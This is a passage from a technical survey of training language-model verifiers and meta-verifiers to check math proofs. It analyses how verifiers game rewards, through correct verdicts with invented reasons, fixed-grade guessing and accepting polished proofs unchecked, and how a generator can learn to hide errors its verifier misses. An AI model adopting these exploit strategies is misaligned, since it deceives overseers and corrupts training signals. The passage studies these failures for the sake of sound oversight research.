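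The critiques had a clearer effect when the system could decline to answer. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. With the smaller generator, the average score, multiplied by 100, was 11.4 for majority voting, 17.6 for the Skywork model, 20.5 for the verifier trained on critiques alone and 32.7 for that verifier after reinforcement learning. Majority voting could not abstain, even when the votes were badly split, so the Skywork model is the fairer comparison. Training on critiques alone apparently taught the verifier something about which answers to distrust.

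All these scores depend on final answers, so a verifier that only compared answers could achieve them too. The scores can't establish that Mirror-Critique's verifier finds errors.

The paper also gives no scores for reinforcement learning without the critiques, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the final result. Its appendix reports only that the base model almost never wrote a usable critique and instead repeated its instructions or copied out the solution. Fine-tuning on critiques solved that problem, but fine-tuning on text with the right format and poor reasoning might have solved it too. *RL Tango*'s verifier also learned to locate errors without such fine-tuning. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains verifiers for coding agents, still lists whether reinforcement learning alone is enough as an open question.

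### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The main objection to Mirror-Critique is that it selects critiques by whether their verdicts are correct, so a critique with the right verdict and an invented reason enters the training data. Showing the small model the true solution weakens this filter, because the model can reach the right verdict by comparing that solution's final answer with the one it is judging, even if what it writes about the steps is wrong.

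Human reviewers checked samples of 30 critiques that had passed the filter and judged the content accurate in 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of another. If the same rates hold for the 170,000 training examples, between 34,000 and 40,000 of them contain faulty analysis, though samples this small leave a wide margin of error.

Even the paper's example critique has a mistake. The problem asks how many games 16 teams must play so that, among any three teams, at least two have met. If we draw a line between each pair of teams that haven't met, the drawing must contain no triangle. The critique instead requires that no three teams lack lines between them, which would mean that no three teams have all played one another. It later gives the correct calculation, 120 − 64 = 56, and rightly rejects the attempt's answer of 65.

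Solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps cause a more systematic problem. For (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4, the filter discards a critique that finds the error in step 2 and ends with "False", but keeps one that defends the step and ends with "True". A verifier trained to imitate the remaining critiques would learn to excuse invalid steps.

*ScalePRM* reports a similar bias when a model checks steps with the reference answer in view. The model tends to pass flawed steps if the final answer is right and to fail sound steps if the answer is wrong. Showing the answer can still help. On ProcessBench, verifiers trained on step verdicts from these checks had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 63.9 for training on single checks without the answer. Taking a majority vote on each step over 16 checks without the answer gave 67.5.

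### Criticizing the critiques

A stricter filter can compare the critique's judgment of each step with a human label. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Mirror-Critique's) did this with step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general model, critiqued one step at a time and stopped at the first wrong step.

Many of these first critiques merely repeated the step's reasoning, so the researchers had the model write a second critique that either checked the step in another way or looked for mistakes in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second critique's verdict matched the human label for every critiqued step. The model then merged each pair of critiques, producing about 4,500 long critiques of whole solutions.

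The second round caught errors that the first critique had missed in 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps in the final data, or 14%. But the filter still doesn't check the reasons. For each step, the researchers sampled 16 second critiques and picked one with the right verdict. If a model has only a 10% chance of judging a step correctly, at least one of 16 independent attempts will be right 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A critique can therefore pass by luck, especially on a hard step.

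The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the critiques and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none. These are averages over six test sets:

| | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9% | 83.9% | 34.1 |
| After fine-tuning on critiques | 40.6% | 82.3% | 54.1 |
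| After reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 81.9% | 67.1 |

This is much better evidence of checking than Mirror-Critique's results, because the model had to locate the error. It also found far more errors while accepting almost as many correct solutions, whereas the verifier that Mahdavi and colleagues trained mostly just became stricter. With fine-tuning alone, it matched the 72-billion-parameter model that had written the critiques, which scored 54.6. But reinforcement learning was never run without the critiques, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the final score of 67.1.

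Even the fully trained model could misunderstand a solution. One of its printed critiques is of an attempt to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Step 3 proposes a false pattern, that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². For n = 0 this gives 1 × 2 = 2, but 2² leaves a remainder of 4. The critique calls the pattern correct and names step 4 as the first error. It also attributes a wrong final answer to step 3, though that answer doesn't appear until step 5.

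### Explaining labels that are already known

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2025) simplified the critic's task further in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*. When they asked GPT-4-turbo to judge solutions unaided, its step verdicts were right 85.1% of the time on grade-school problems but only 59.7% on competition problems. They then gave it each step's label and asked it only to explain why the step was right or wrong.

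MATH-Minos is a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained in two stages. It was fine-tuned first on 30,000 of these explained solutions, then on about 440,000 binary labels to output a score. It writes no critique when it judges a solution, so the explanations can help only through what it learned from them in the first stage.

The whole-solution version picked a right answer from 256 solutions per problem 87.3% of the time on grade-school problems and 37.4% on competition problems. The same model without the explanations scored 86.2% and 35.9%. The gain on competition problems amounts to seven or eight of 500 problems. When the verifiers supplied the reward for training a generator, the explanations added 1.8 and 1.5 points.

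These gains are small, but the study includes controls that the other two lack. The researchers tried using the same amount of GPT-4 text to teach the model worked solutions instead of critiques, and this made almost no difference. They also varied who wrote the explanations:

| Source of explanations | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 87.3% | 37.4% |
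| Qwen2-72B | 87.5% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.4% | 34.5% |

Although all three writers received the labels, training on explanations from the smallest one left the verifier slightly worse than training without explanations. If critiques helped only by teaching a format, the choice of writer should have mattered less. This suggests that poor reasons do some harm, though differences of a point or two could partly be chance.

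Gao and colleagues also tested 600 solutions with right answers but flawed steps. The verifier trained with explanations classified 92% of them as flawed, compared with 74% for the one trained on labels alone. Comparing final answers can't produce this improvement, because all the answers were right. But the solutions came from the training set, so the verifier may have memorized some of them or their explanations.

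Known labels don't guarantee sound explanations either. Some of the labels came from Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatically estimated labels, and reviewers found only 76% of a sample of its competition-problem labels correct. They judged about 85% of GPT-4-turbo's explanations of single steps reasonable. The faulty explanations included some that gave reasons unrelated to the step and some that failed to find the error. If mistakes were independent, all the explanations for a seven-step solution would be sound only 32% of the time (0.85⁷).

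### Do the reasons themselves help?

*ScalePRM* compares a verifier trained to give only step verdicts with one trained to give written reasons as well. On ProcessBench, the version without reasons scored slightly higher, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7. But the version that wrote reasons was a better source of rewards for a generator. With it, the generator reached 41.1% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 34.0% when the verifier gave only step verdicts and 33.5% when it gave only a verdict on the whole solution. Writing reasons may make a verifier harder to exploit even if it doesn't help the verifier locate more errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the generator's accuracy was higher.

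How a verifier learns from critiques may matter as much as the quality of the critiques. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student, but only the teacher saw a reference solution. A generator then revised its solutions using the student's feedback for up to 20 rounds. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's critiques brought no gain, and reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only a little.

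They attribute this to fine-tuning, which trains the student only on text the teacher wrote. When the student writes its own critique, it soon departs from that text and has to continue from a point unlike its training data. They therefore used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the critique and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Combined with rewards for correct verdicts, this raised the generator's final accuracy on hard problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. On problems the generator had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy roughly doubled to 5.5%.

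Differences between the student models may explain why ordinary fine-tuning failed here while DeepCritic achieved a 20-point gain. DeepCritic trained an older model that seldom examined steps in depth, and that model learned from one ten times its size. Qwen3-8B could already reason at length and learned from a copy of itself, so it had less to gain from seeing what a long critique looks like.

Wu and Raghunathan isolated the effect of the written feedback by replacing every verdict with the true one and changing only the feedback. On hard problems, the untrained model's critiques raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a message that only called the solution incorrect. The trained model's critiques added another 3.2 points. Since the verdicts were identical, the extra gain must have come from the text. The trained model's critiques may have identified errors more accurately, but they could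 also have suggested a better method or revealed part of the answer. Comparing them with experts' accounts of the errors, as VerifierBench does, would help distinguish these explanations.

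## Does rewarding the critique itself help, and who checks the checker?

Selecting critiques by their verdicts lets invented reasons into the training data. Researchers can instead score each critique during reinforcement learning and make that score part of the reward. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2 because the verifier could otherwise earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right grade, even if none of the errors it listed existed.

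Experts give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. The verifier lists the problems it finds before predicting the grade, but the score reward, R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|, depends only on the predicted grade s′ and the expert's grade s. The format reward, R_format, is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a grade, and 0 otherwise.

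### How the meta-verifier changes the reward

Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier to judge the critiques:

1. They trained a first verifier with the basic recipe.
2. Experts graded its critiques 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. They trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades, using the same kind of format and score rewards.
4. They trained the verifier further with the reward R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique.

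A critique gets 0 if all its objections are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if its objections hold up but it describes something inaccurately or predicts a grade that doesn't fit the problems it found. Otherwise it gets 1.

Suppose a verifier correctly scores a worthless proof 0 but bases the score on an invented objection. It earns 1 under the basic recipe but 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 under the new reward, provided the meta-verifier rejects the objection. If the program averaged the score and meta rewards instead of multiplying them, the verifier would still earn 0.5.

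The meta reward also lets the verifier learn from proofs that every response grades correctly. If eight responses all give a worthless proof 0, but only two name a real error, the basic recipe rewards all eight equally, so the model learns nothing from them. With the meta reward, the two good critiques get an advantage of +1.73 and the six bad ones get −0.58.

A critique that identifies only a real but minor error gets partial credit. For example, the flawed proof about circles in *AdvancedMathBench* has a fatal gap in step 9 and a minor sign error in step 5. If a critique mentions only the sign error and gives the proof 0, the grade is correct but too harsh for that error, so the reward is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it gives the proof 0.5, the grade fits the error but is half a point too high, so the reward is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

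The basic recipe also rewards a verifier that doesn't read the proof. If the three grades are equally common, always answering 0.5 earns an average of (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 2/3. The table compares several such strategies, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules perfectly:

| Strategy | Average reward, basic recipe | Average reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5, with an invented objection | 0.67 | 0 |
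| Always 0.5, with no objection | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always 0, with an invented objection | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always 1, with no objection | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The meta-verifier removes most of the reward for guessing, but not the reward for accepting every proof. Accepting every proof becomes the best of these strategies because it raises no objections that the meta-verifier could reject.

### Did the critiques improve?

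On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its grades became neither more nor less accurate. The critiques can't have improved simply because the verifier stopped reporting errors, since it would then have given flawed proofs full marks and its accuracy would have dropped.

The main weakness of this result is that the same meta-verifier supplied the training reward and measured critique quality. Training can raise the scores it gives if the verifier identifies more real errors, but also if the verifier learns to phrase objections in ways that the meta-verifier scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the second kind of increase when they optimized generators against small reward models.

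Experts could settle the question by grading critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which. Shao and colleagues report only the meta-verifier's scores for this comparison, but they offer some indirect support. They later used the meta-verifier's judgments to label new proofs automatically, and the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

### Rewarding verdicts or reasons

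*AdvancedMathBench* includes a comparison that avoids this circularity. Its developers trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with GRPO in two ways, once rewarding only the verdict and once rewarding the reasons as well. For the second version, GPT-OSS-120B compared each critique with an expert's analysis and assigned the same credits as in VerifierBench. *AdvancedMathBench* then scored both versions' verdicts against expert labels on 94 held-out proofs:

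| | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Verdict rewarded | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Verdict and reasons rewarded | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the verifier stricter. Its true negative rate (TNR) rose by 15.7 points, but its true positive rate (TPR) fell by 10.6. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the TNR by another 4.8 points without lowering the TPR further, which is consistent with the verifier having become better at finding errors.

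But the sample is too small to establish this. The published percentages suggest that about 60 of the 94 proofs were flawed, so a gain of 4.8 points is about three proofs. Even if all 94 were flawed, the gain would be fewer than five proofs. If the two versions disagreed on a fifth of the 60 flawed proofs, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points, which is larger than the gain. Two training runs with the same reward could also differ by a few points.

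The comparison also covers only verdicts, so it can't show whether rewarding the reasons improved them. Shao and colleagues measured the reasons, but they used the same model that had supplied the reward. Together the two studies make it plausible that the method helps, but neither independently measures the quality of the reasons.

### What the reward encourages

In the *AdvancedMathBench* scheme, a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason still gets a reward of 0.5. This half credit can have the same effect as full credit. Suppose 6 of 16 responses reject a flawed proof for invented reasons and the other 10 accept it. The rejections get 0.5 each and the acceptances 0, so their advantages are +1.29 and −0.77. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Half credit lowers the advantage of a badly reasoned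 rejection only if another response to the same proof has better reasons, which is least likely on the hardest proofs.

If the proof is worthless and the meta-verifier catches the invented objections, Shao and colleagues' scheme gives all 16 responses a reward of 0. The verifier then learns neither to invent objections nor that the proof is flawed.

The schemes also encourage different numbers of objections. Suppose a verifier has found a proof's fatal error and suspects that an earlier step contains a small one. Under Shao and colleagues' rules, the critique already gets a reward of 1, so a second objection can't raise the reward and halves it if unfounded. The safest policy is to name only the error the verifier is sure of. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a critique loses a quarter of the credit for leaving out a real earlier error or for adding a minor false objection. Adding the second objection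 therefore raises the expected credit if the suspected error is more likely than not to be real.

A verifier that makes only safe objections may miss errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of models that review computer code, found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Penalizing invented objections can therefore mean finding fewer real errors. The right balance depends on how the critique will be used, since one sound objection is enough to reject a proof but revising it requires a full list.

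### The regress of checkers

Training a verifier against a meta-verifier can reinforce any kind of bad critique that the meta-verifier accepts, just as training a generator against a verifier can reinforce bad solutions that the verifier accepts. A likely example is a vague objection such as "step 4 needs more justification", which is at least partly true of most long proofs. If the meta-verifier tends to accept this objection, the verifier can attach it to every proof it rejects.

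The meta-verifier is trained with the same flaw it was meant to fix. Shao and colleagues reward it for predicting the expert's grade of a critique, so it can get the full reward while giving a bad reason for that grade. A third model could check its reasons, but that model would need to be checked too.

Experiments outside proof checking suggest that models which judge arguments take shortcuts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges read exchanges between a critic and a model that proposed an answer. Some judges restated a participant's claim as if they had verified it, or accepted whatever the two participants agreed on. GPT-OSS did its own checking when it saw only one side, but took shortcuts when it had opening statements from both, even when its verdict was right. When judges wrongly accepted an answer to a programming problem, they had run only the test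 cases the participants supplied 35% to 70% of the time, depending on the models.

But two Qwen3.5 models worked out or tested the answer themselves, rather than taking a shortcut, in nearly every case where they reached a correct verdict. These judges also weren't trained as meta-verifiers, so the study shows that such shortcuts are possible but doesn't measure how common they are in a system like DeepSeekMath-V2.

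Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges carry only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44 between their errors. If a verifier and its checker each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors would get past both if their misses were independent, but about 11% would with a correlation of 0.44. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a review of models that judge other models' judgments, also cites only modest improvements. In one study, meta-judges were about as consistent as single judges and only slightly less influenced by the order of the options.

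A checker can be more independent if it hasn't seen the earlier discussion. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems with one critic that followed a proof's revisions and another that started fresh. On one problem, the first critic accepted seven intermediate versions and the fresh critic rejected all seven. Human referees judged the final proof incomplete. This is only one problem, but it suggests that even a copy of the same model can be a useful second checker if it doesn't inherit the first one's assumptions.

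### Is a named error easier to check?

Shao and colleagues respond to the regress of checkers by arguing that each level has an easier task. A verifier must search a whole proof for mistakes, while a meta-verifier only has to judge the mistakes the verifier names. If checking gets easier at each level, a fairly weak meta-verifier could still improve a strong verifier.

Good evidence for this comes from Nie and colleagues, whose system OSVerify splits verification between two jobs. A proposer searches the proof and its parts for possible errors, and a validator judges whether each one is real and serious. They compared this with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution. The table gives the share of invalid solutions rejected when each method could reject at most 5% of the valid ones, with GPT-OSS-120B in every role:

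| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Propose errors, then check each one | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| Same, with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, the untrained version of OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the invalid solutions and voting rejected 41.4%, so extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage. Part of the gain may come from searching the proof in pieces rather than from checking named errors. The researchers chose each method's rejection threshold using the test solutions, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

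The gain from training the validator is harder to interpret. In Putnam100, the valid solutions are official and the invalid ones come from language models. The training data included similar Putnam problems, and the researchers labeled every objection to a valid solution as unfounded. If those valid solutions were also official, the validator could earn rewards by recognizing the style of an official solution and dismissing any objection to it. Training added 19 points on Putnam100 but only 4 on FirstProof-Eval, and it slightly lowered the result on Hard2Verify. Either a style shortcut or ordinary familiarity with Putnam problems would produce this pattern.

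Nie and colleagues explain the lack of improvement on Hard2Verify differently. A validator can only confirm errors that the proposer has raised, and the untrained validator was already confirming flaws in nearly as many solutions as the proposer's objections allowed.

An earlier study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), tested whether judging keeps getting easier when people critique critiques. People answered 64 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese school mathematics exam. They got 66.3% right on their own, 82.5% when they first critiqued two other people's solutions, and 90.6% when they also judged two critiques. Much of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A majority vote over critiques, with about the same total effort, reached 86.6%, so judging the critiques added only two or three correct answers.

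The language models in the study did worse. When Qwen2.5-14B judged critiques with one right and one wrong input, it gave the right answer 55.7% of the time. When both inputs were wrong, it recovered the right answer only 1.6% of the time. The model dates from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, but the result shows how a second level of checking can fail. The model followed the first level when it was unanimous and did little better than guessing when it was split.

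Naming an error also doesn't help a checker that lacks the knowledge to assess it. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested a system on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them flawed. The system tries to expand each step into a detailed argument, and it must re-examine any error it thinks it has found before rejecting the proof. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs, compared with 8 for an ordinary reading of the whole proof, but it failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.

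One of those three relied on its field's convention that a certain kind of group is always "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it. The model lacked this background knowledge, so it treated the unstated assumption as a gap. A second check by the same model couldn't fix the error because the same knowledge was still missing.

### Meta-verifiers that see an expert's analysis

Another way to check the checker is to give the meta-verifier a human description of the errors, as *AdvancedMathBench* does. With that help, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with experts about nearly all the critiques, although on its own it missed most of the benchmark's flawed proofs.

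*ProofCouncil* describes a case that suggests such help can improve a model's judgment of how serious a gap is, even when the model can partly find the gap without it. The paper's critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim which the cited papers didn't establish. Given only this proof, GPT-5.5 Pro partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it judged the missing part to be substantial and recommended major revisions.

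Using an expert's analysis to check critiques ends the regress with a person, but this has two drawbacks. The *AdvancedMathBench* developers needed about 2,000 expert annotations to train their verifier. The meta-verifier can also judge critiques only of proofs that an expert has read, so it can't reward critiques of the new proofs that a generator writes during training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead end the regress with a program by taking their step labels from Lean.

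Once trained, Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier can judge critiques of any proof without an expert's analysis. But it learned from experts' grades of an early verifier's critiques, and the verifier changes as training continues. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference solutions and rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. A meta-verifier could likewise lose accuracy as critiques become more convincing, so experts would need to grade new critiques from time to time.

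### Critiques that find nothing

When a critique reports no errors, the meta-verifier has no objection to check. To find missed errors, it would have to search the whole proof, which is the verifier's job. Shao and colleagues therefore tell it to consider such a critique reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. They also tell it to ignore a critique's positive comments about the proof, justified or not.

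The meta reward therefore discourages invented objections but not missed errors. If a verifier accepts a proof because it looks finished, and the expert also gave it full marks, the verifier earns the full reward without checking anything. If the proof is flawed, only the score reward penalizes accepting it, and that reward depends on the expert's grade. The method does little to discourage verifiers from accepting proofs because they look polished, although false acceptances are the errors a generator can exploit most easily.

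A meta-verifier with an expert's analysis of a proof can recognize when a verifier missed an error, because the error is in the analysis. But a verifier that reports no errors in a flawed proof is accepting it, so the verdict already shows that it missed the error. When the proof is valid, even this meta-verifier can't distinguish a careful acceptance from a careless one.

The same gap affects the generator in DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes a proof and then a critique of its own work. Its reward, for a response in the right format, is

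R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta

where R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof, R_score measures how closely the generator's own grade matches the verifier's, and R_meta is the quality of its critique. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing, and one that correctly describes the fatal error earns 0.24. This encourages the generator to admit its mistakes.

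But if the verifier misses the fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, the incentive reverses. The generator then earns the full reward of 1 for claiming that the proof is perfect, and only 0.76 for reporting the error and giving itself a score of 0. The generator therefore learns to report only the errors that its verifier can find.

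## What else reduces reliance on shortcuts?

Rewarding good critiques discourages invented objections, but it does little to stop a verifier from accepting a flawed proof that looks finished. Changing the training data can make a proof's appearance less predictive of its label. Checking each proof several times, or in smaller pieces, can catch errors that a single reading misses.

### Varying how the proofs are written

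A verifier can't use writing style as a shortcut if every style is equally common among valid and invalid proofs. To get closer to this balance, Yang and colleagues varied the source of the problems, the model that wrote each proof, and the method of writing in ProofVerifier's training data. A model might write a proof from scratch, rephrase a reference proof, or fill in key steps that the researchers have hidden. This last method is especially useful because it produces invalid proofs that read like official solutions.

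The researchers removed each kind of variety in turn and trained the 8-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps:

| Training data | Share of data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76.8% |
| Without varied generators | 38.7% | 74.1% |
| Without varied problem sources | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| Without varied writing methods | 32.2% | 69.9% |

Each cut also removed more than half the data, so the drops may come from having less data as well as less variety. Comparisons on this test set have a standard error of about three points, so only the largest drop is clearly more than noise. The run with that drop was also short of invalid proofs, which may explain part of it.

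The full training set still links style to correctness. These are its main groups:

| How the proof was written | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Reference proof | 3,688 | 0 |
| Reference proof, rephrased | 6,394 | 825 |
| From scratch | 2,777 | 2,665 |
| Reference proof with hidden steps filled in | 657 | 1,653 |
| Refusal or empty answer | 0 | 1,489 |

Knowing only how each proof was written is enough to guess about 79% of the labels correctly, compared with 66% by always answering "valid". To use this shortcut, a verifier would have to recognize the writing method from the text, which is easy for empty answers but harder for the rest. Proofs written from scratch are almost evenly split between valid and invalid, so knowing the method barely helps with them.

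### Repairing flawed proofs

A more direct way to break the link is to add a corrected version of each flawed proof. The developers of *AdvancedMathBench* did this as one of three additions to the verifier they had trained with rewards for both verdicts and reasons. Each row below includes the changes above it, and the scores are for verdicts on the same 94 held-out proofs as before:

| | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
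|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reasons rewarded | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Hard cases added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |

The hard cases were proofs on which repeated checks had disagreed, and experts labeled them. Most of these proofs were flawed, so the verifier could do well in training by rejecting anything that looked difficult. It caught more errors, but it also rejected 43% of the valid proofs.

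To restore the balance, the developers gave the experts' suggested corrections to the models that had written the flawed proofs. The models revised their proofs, and about 1,200 revisions passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5. Adding these to the training data raised the TPR by 24.6 points and lowered the TNR by only 2.8. The test set had about 34 valid proofs, so the TPR gain means the verifier accepted about eight more of them.

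A repaired proof has the same topic as the original and probably much of the same wording, so a verifier can't use those cues to tell them apart. But the repairs also evened out the numbers of valid and invalid proofs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this balance from the effect of pairing each proof with its repair. Adding 1,200 unrelated valid proofs in a comparison run would have separated them. Some repaired proofs probably still contain errors that the checking models missed. Repairs may also leave traces, such as an extra paragraph of justification, that a verifier could learn to recognize.

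### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

In the last row of the table, the verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This rule, called pessimistic verification, suits a verifier that misses real errors more often than it reports false ones. Suppose one check detects a particular error 40% of the time. The probability that at least one of eight independent checks detects it is then 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. A majority vote of five checks would do worse than a single check, detecting the error only 32% of the time.

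The rule also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 3% of valid proofs, eight independent checks together reject about 22% of them (1 − 0.97⁸).

On 300 solutions to olympiad-style problems, Huang and colleagues found that rejecting a proof after any objection improved results steadily as the number of checks grew, while majority voting barely changed them.

The figure of 98% depends on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that 40% of flawed proofs look so polished that no check ever finds the error, and that each check finds two-thirds of the errors in the others. One check still catches 40% of flawed proofs overall, but eight checks catch only 60%, and further checks add almost nothing. If q is the chance that one check catches the error in a given proof, n checks catch a share of

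1 − average of (1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches the share of flawed proofs for which q is above zero. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same kind of upper limit, set by the errors that all the checks miss.

The checks in *AdvancedMathBench* were far from independent. A single check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, so eight independent checks would all have accepted only 0.814⁸, or 19%, but all eight accepted 79.4%. Using eight checks therefore rejected few additional valid proofs, but it also caught fewer flawed ones than independent checks would have. One check missed 23% of the flawed proofs and all eight missed 15%, so about two-thirds of the misses remained. A shared surface cue could explain this, but so could errors that were too hard for the model to find.

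Barkallah and colleagues saw even less benefit on research-level proofs, where repeating an ordinary reading with GPT-5.5 found almost no additional errors. Huang and Yang (2025) are more optimistic in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their system accepts a solution only after five clean checks, and it solved five of the six problems with each of three models. They say a few more runs would very likely catch a critical error the verifier had missed, but they didn't measure this. But in a similar system described by Dang and colleagues, most of the proofs that passed all five checks were wrong.

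Voting among several verifiers, even a large panel, may not help if each one's errors cluster, because whole groups of responses can then get wrong verdicts together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one verifier's errors on different responses to the same problem were correlated, although differences in difficulty between problems may account for some of this.

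Different kinds of checks are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks a solution one rewriting step at a time with two judges that read the whole solution. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. A combined system can't get all of the other 13 right, because it would have to know which check to trust. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. Its developers found that the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so they switched to a more independent checker.

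Varying the prompts can lead a verifier to reject correct proofs if the prompts are strict. Some prompts that Naik and colleagues had tuned for finding errors led small models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

### Labeling the generator's newest proofs

As a generator improves, it writes flawed proofs that its verifier rarely catches. These are the most useful examples for retraining the verifier, but they are also slow for experts to label. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling for DeepSeekMath-V2 with this rule:

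1. The verifier writes n critiques of a proof, each with a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every critique that reports a problem m times. A critique counts as confirmed if most of the assessments support it.
3. If at least k confirmed critiques give the lowest grade that any critique gave, the proof receives that grade.
4. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported problems, the proof receives a 1.
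5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and two critiques grade a proof 0 while the other six grade it 1. The label is 0 if the meta-verifier confirms both objections and 1 if it confirms neither. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

The rule can turn an error that the verifier detects only occasionally into a reliable training example. If one critique has a 5% chance of detecting a gap, eight independent critiques all miss it 66% of the time, but 64 all miss it only 4% of the time. More critiques also produce more false objections, but the meta-verifier can dismiss them. Under a rule that rejects a proof after any objection, one false objection would be enough to reject a correct proof.

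If every critique misses a gap, though, the flawed proof gets the label 1, and training rewards the verifier for accepting it. The rule can therefore reinforce a shortcut that all the critiques share. Shao and colleagues give no figure for how well the automatic labels agreed with experts' judgments or for how often the label 1 was wrong.

### Training against a model that invents errors

Researchers can also train a second model to look for a verifier's weaknesses. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, start with a correct step from a worked solution and have one model rewrite it. A process reward model then judges the new step. The rewards are:

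| Outcome | Rewriter | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, rejected | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, rejected | −1 | −1 |

The two models train in turns. Half of the process reward model's training steps are correct originals, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the rewriter, so that the reward model can still detect older kinds of errors. In one example, the rewriter first miscounted the odd faces of a die and later took a plain average of probabilities where a weighted one was needed.

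Juneja and colleagues used the trained model to guide four solvers on five benchmarks. They report average accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the best earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of unfamiliar exam problems. Averaging the individual scores they publish gives smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points. The method did no better than the earlier model on new problems from the dataset used in training. The gains came from other benchmarks, as one would expect if the training had removed shortcuts specific to the original data.

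The model also worked well as a reward for training a generator, which is a harder test because the generator can learn to exploit the model's weaknesses. On MATH-500, a 12-billion-parameter generator reached 86.8% when trained with this reward, 83.0% with the earlier process reward model and 80.0% with final-answer rewards. These accuracies count only final answers, but in one example the model rejected a solution that canceled a factor equal to zero and still reached the right answer.

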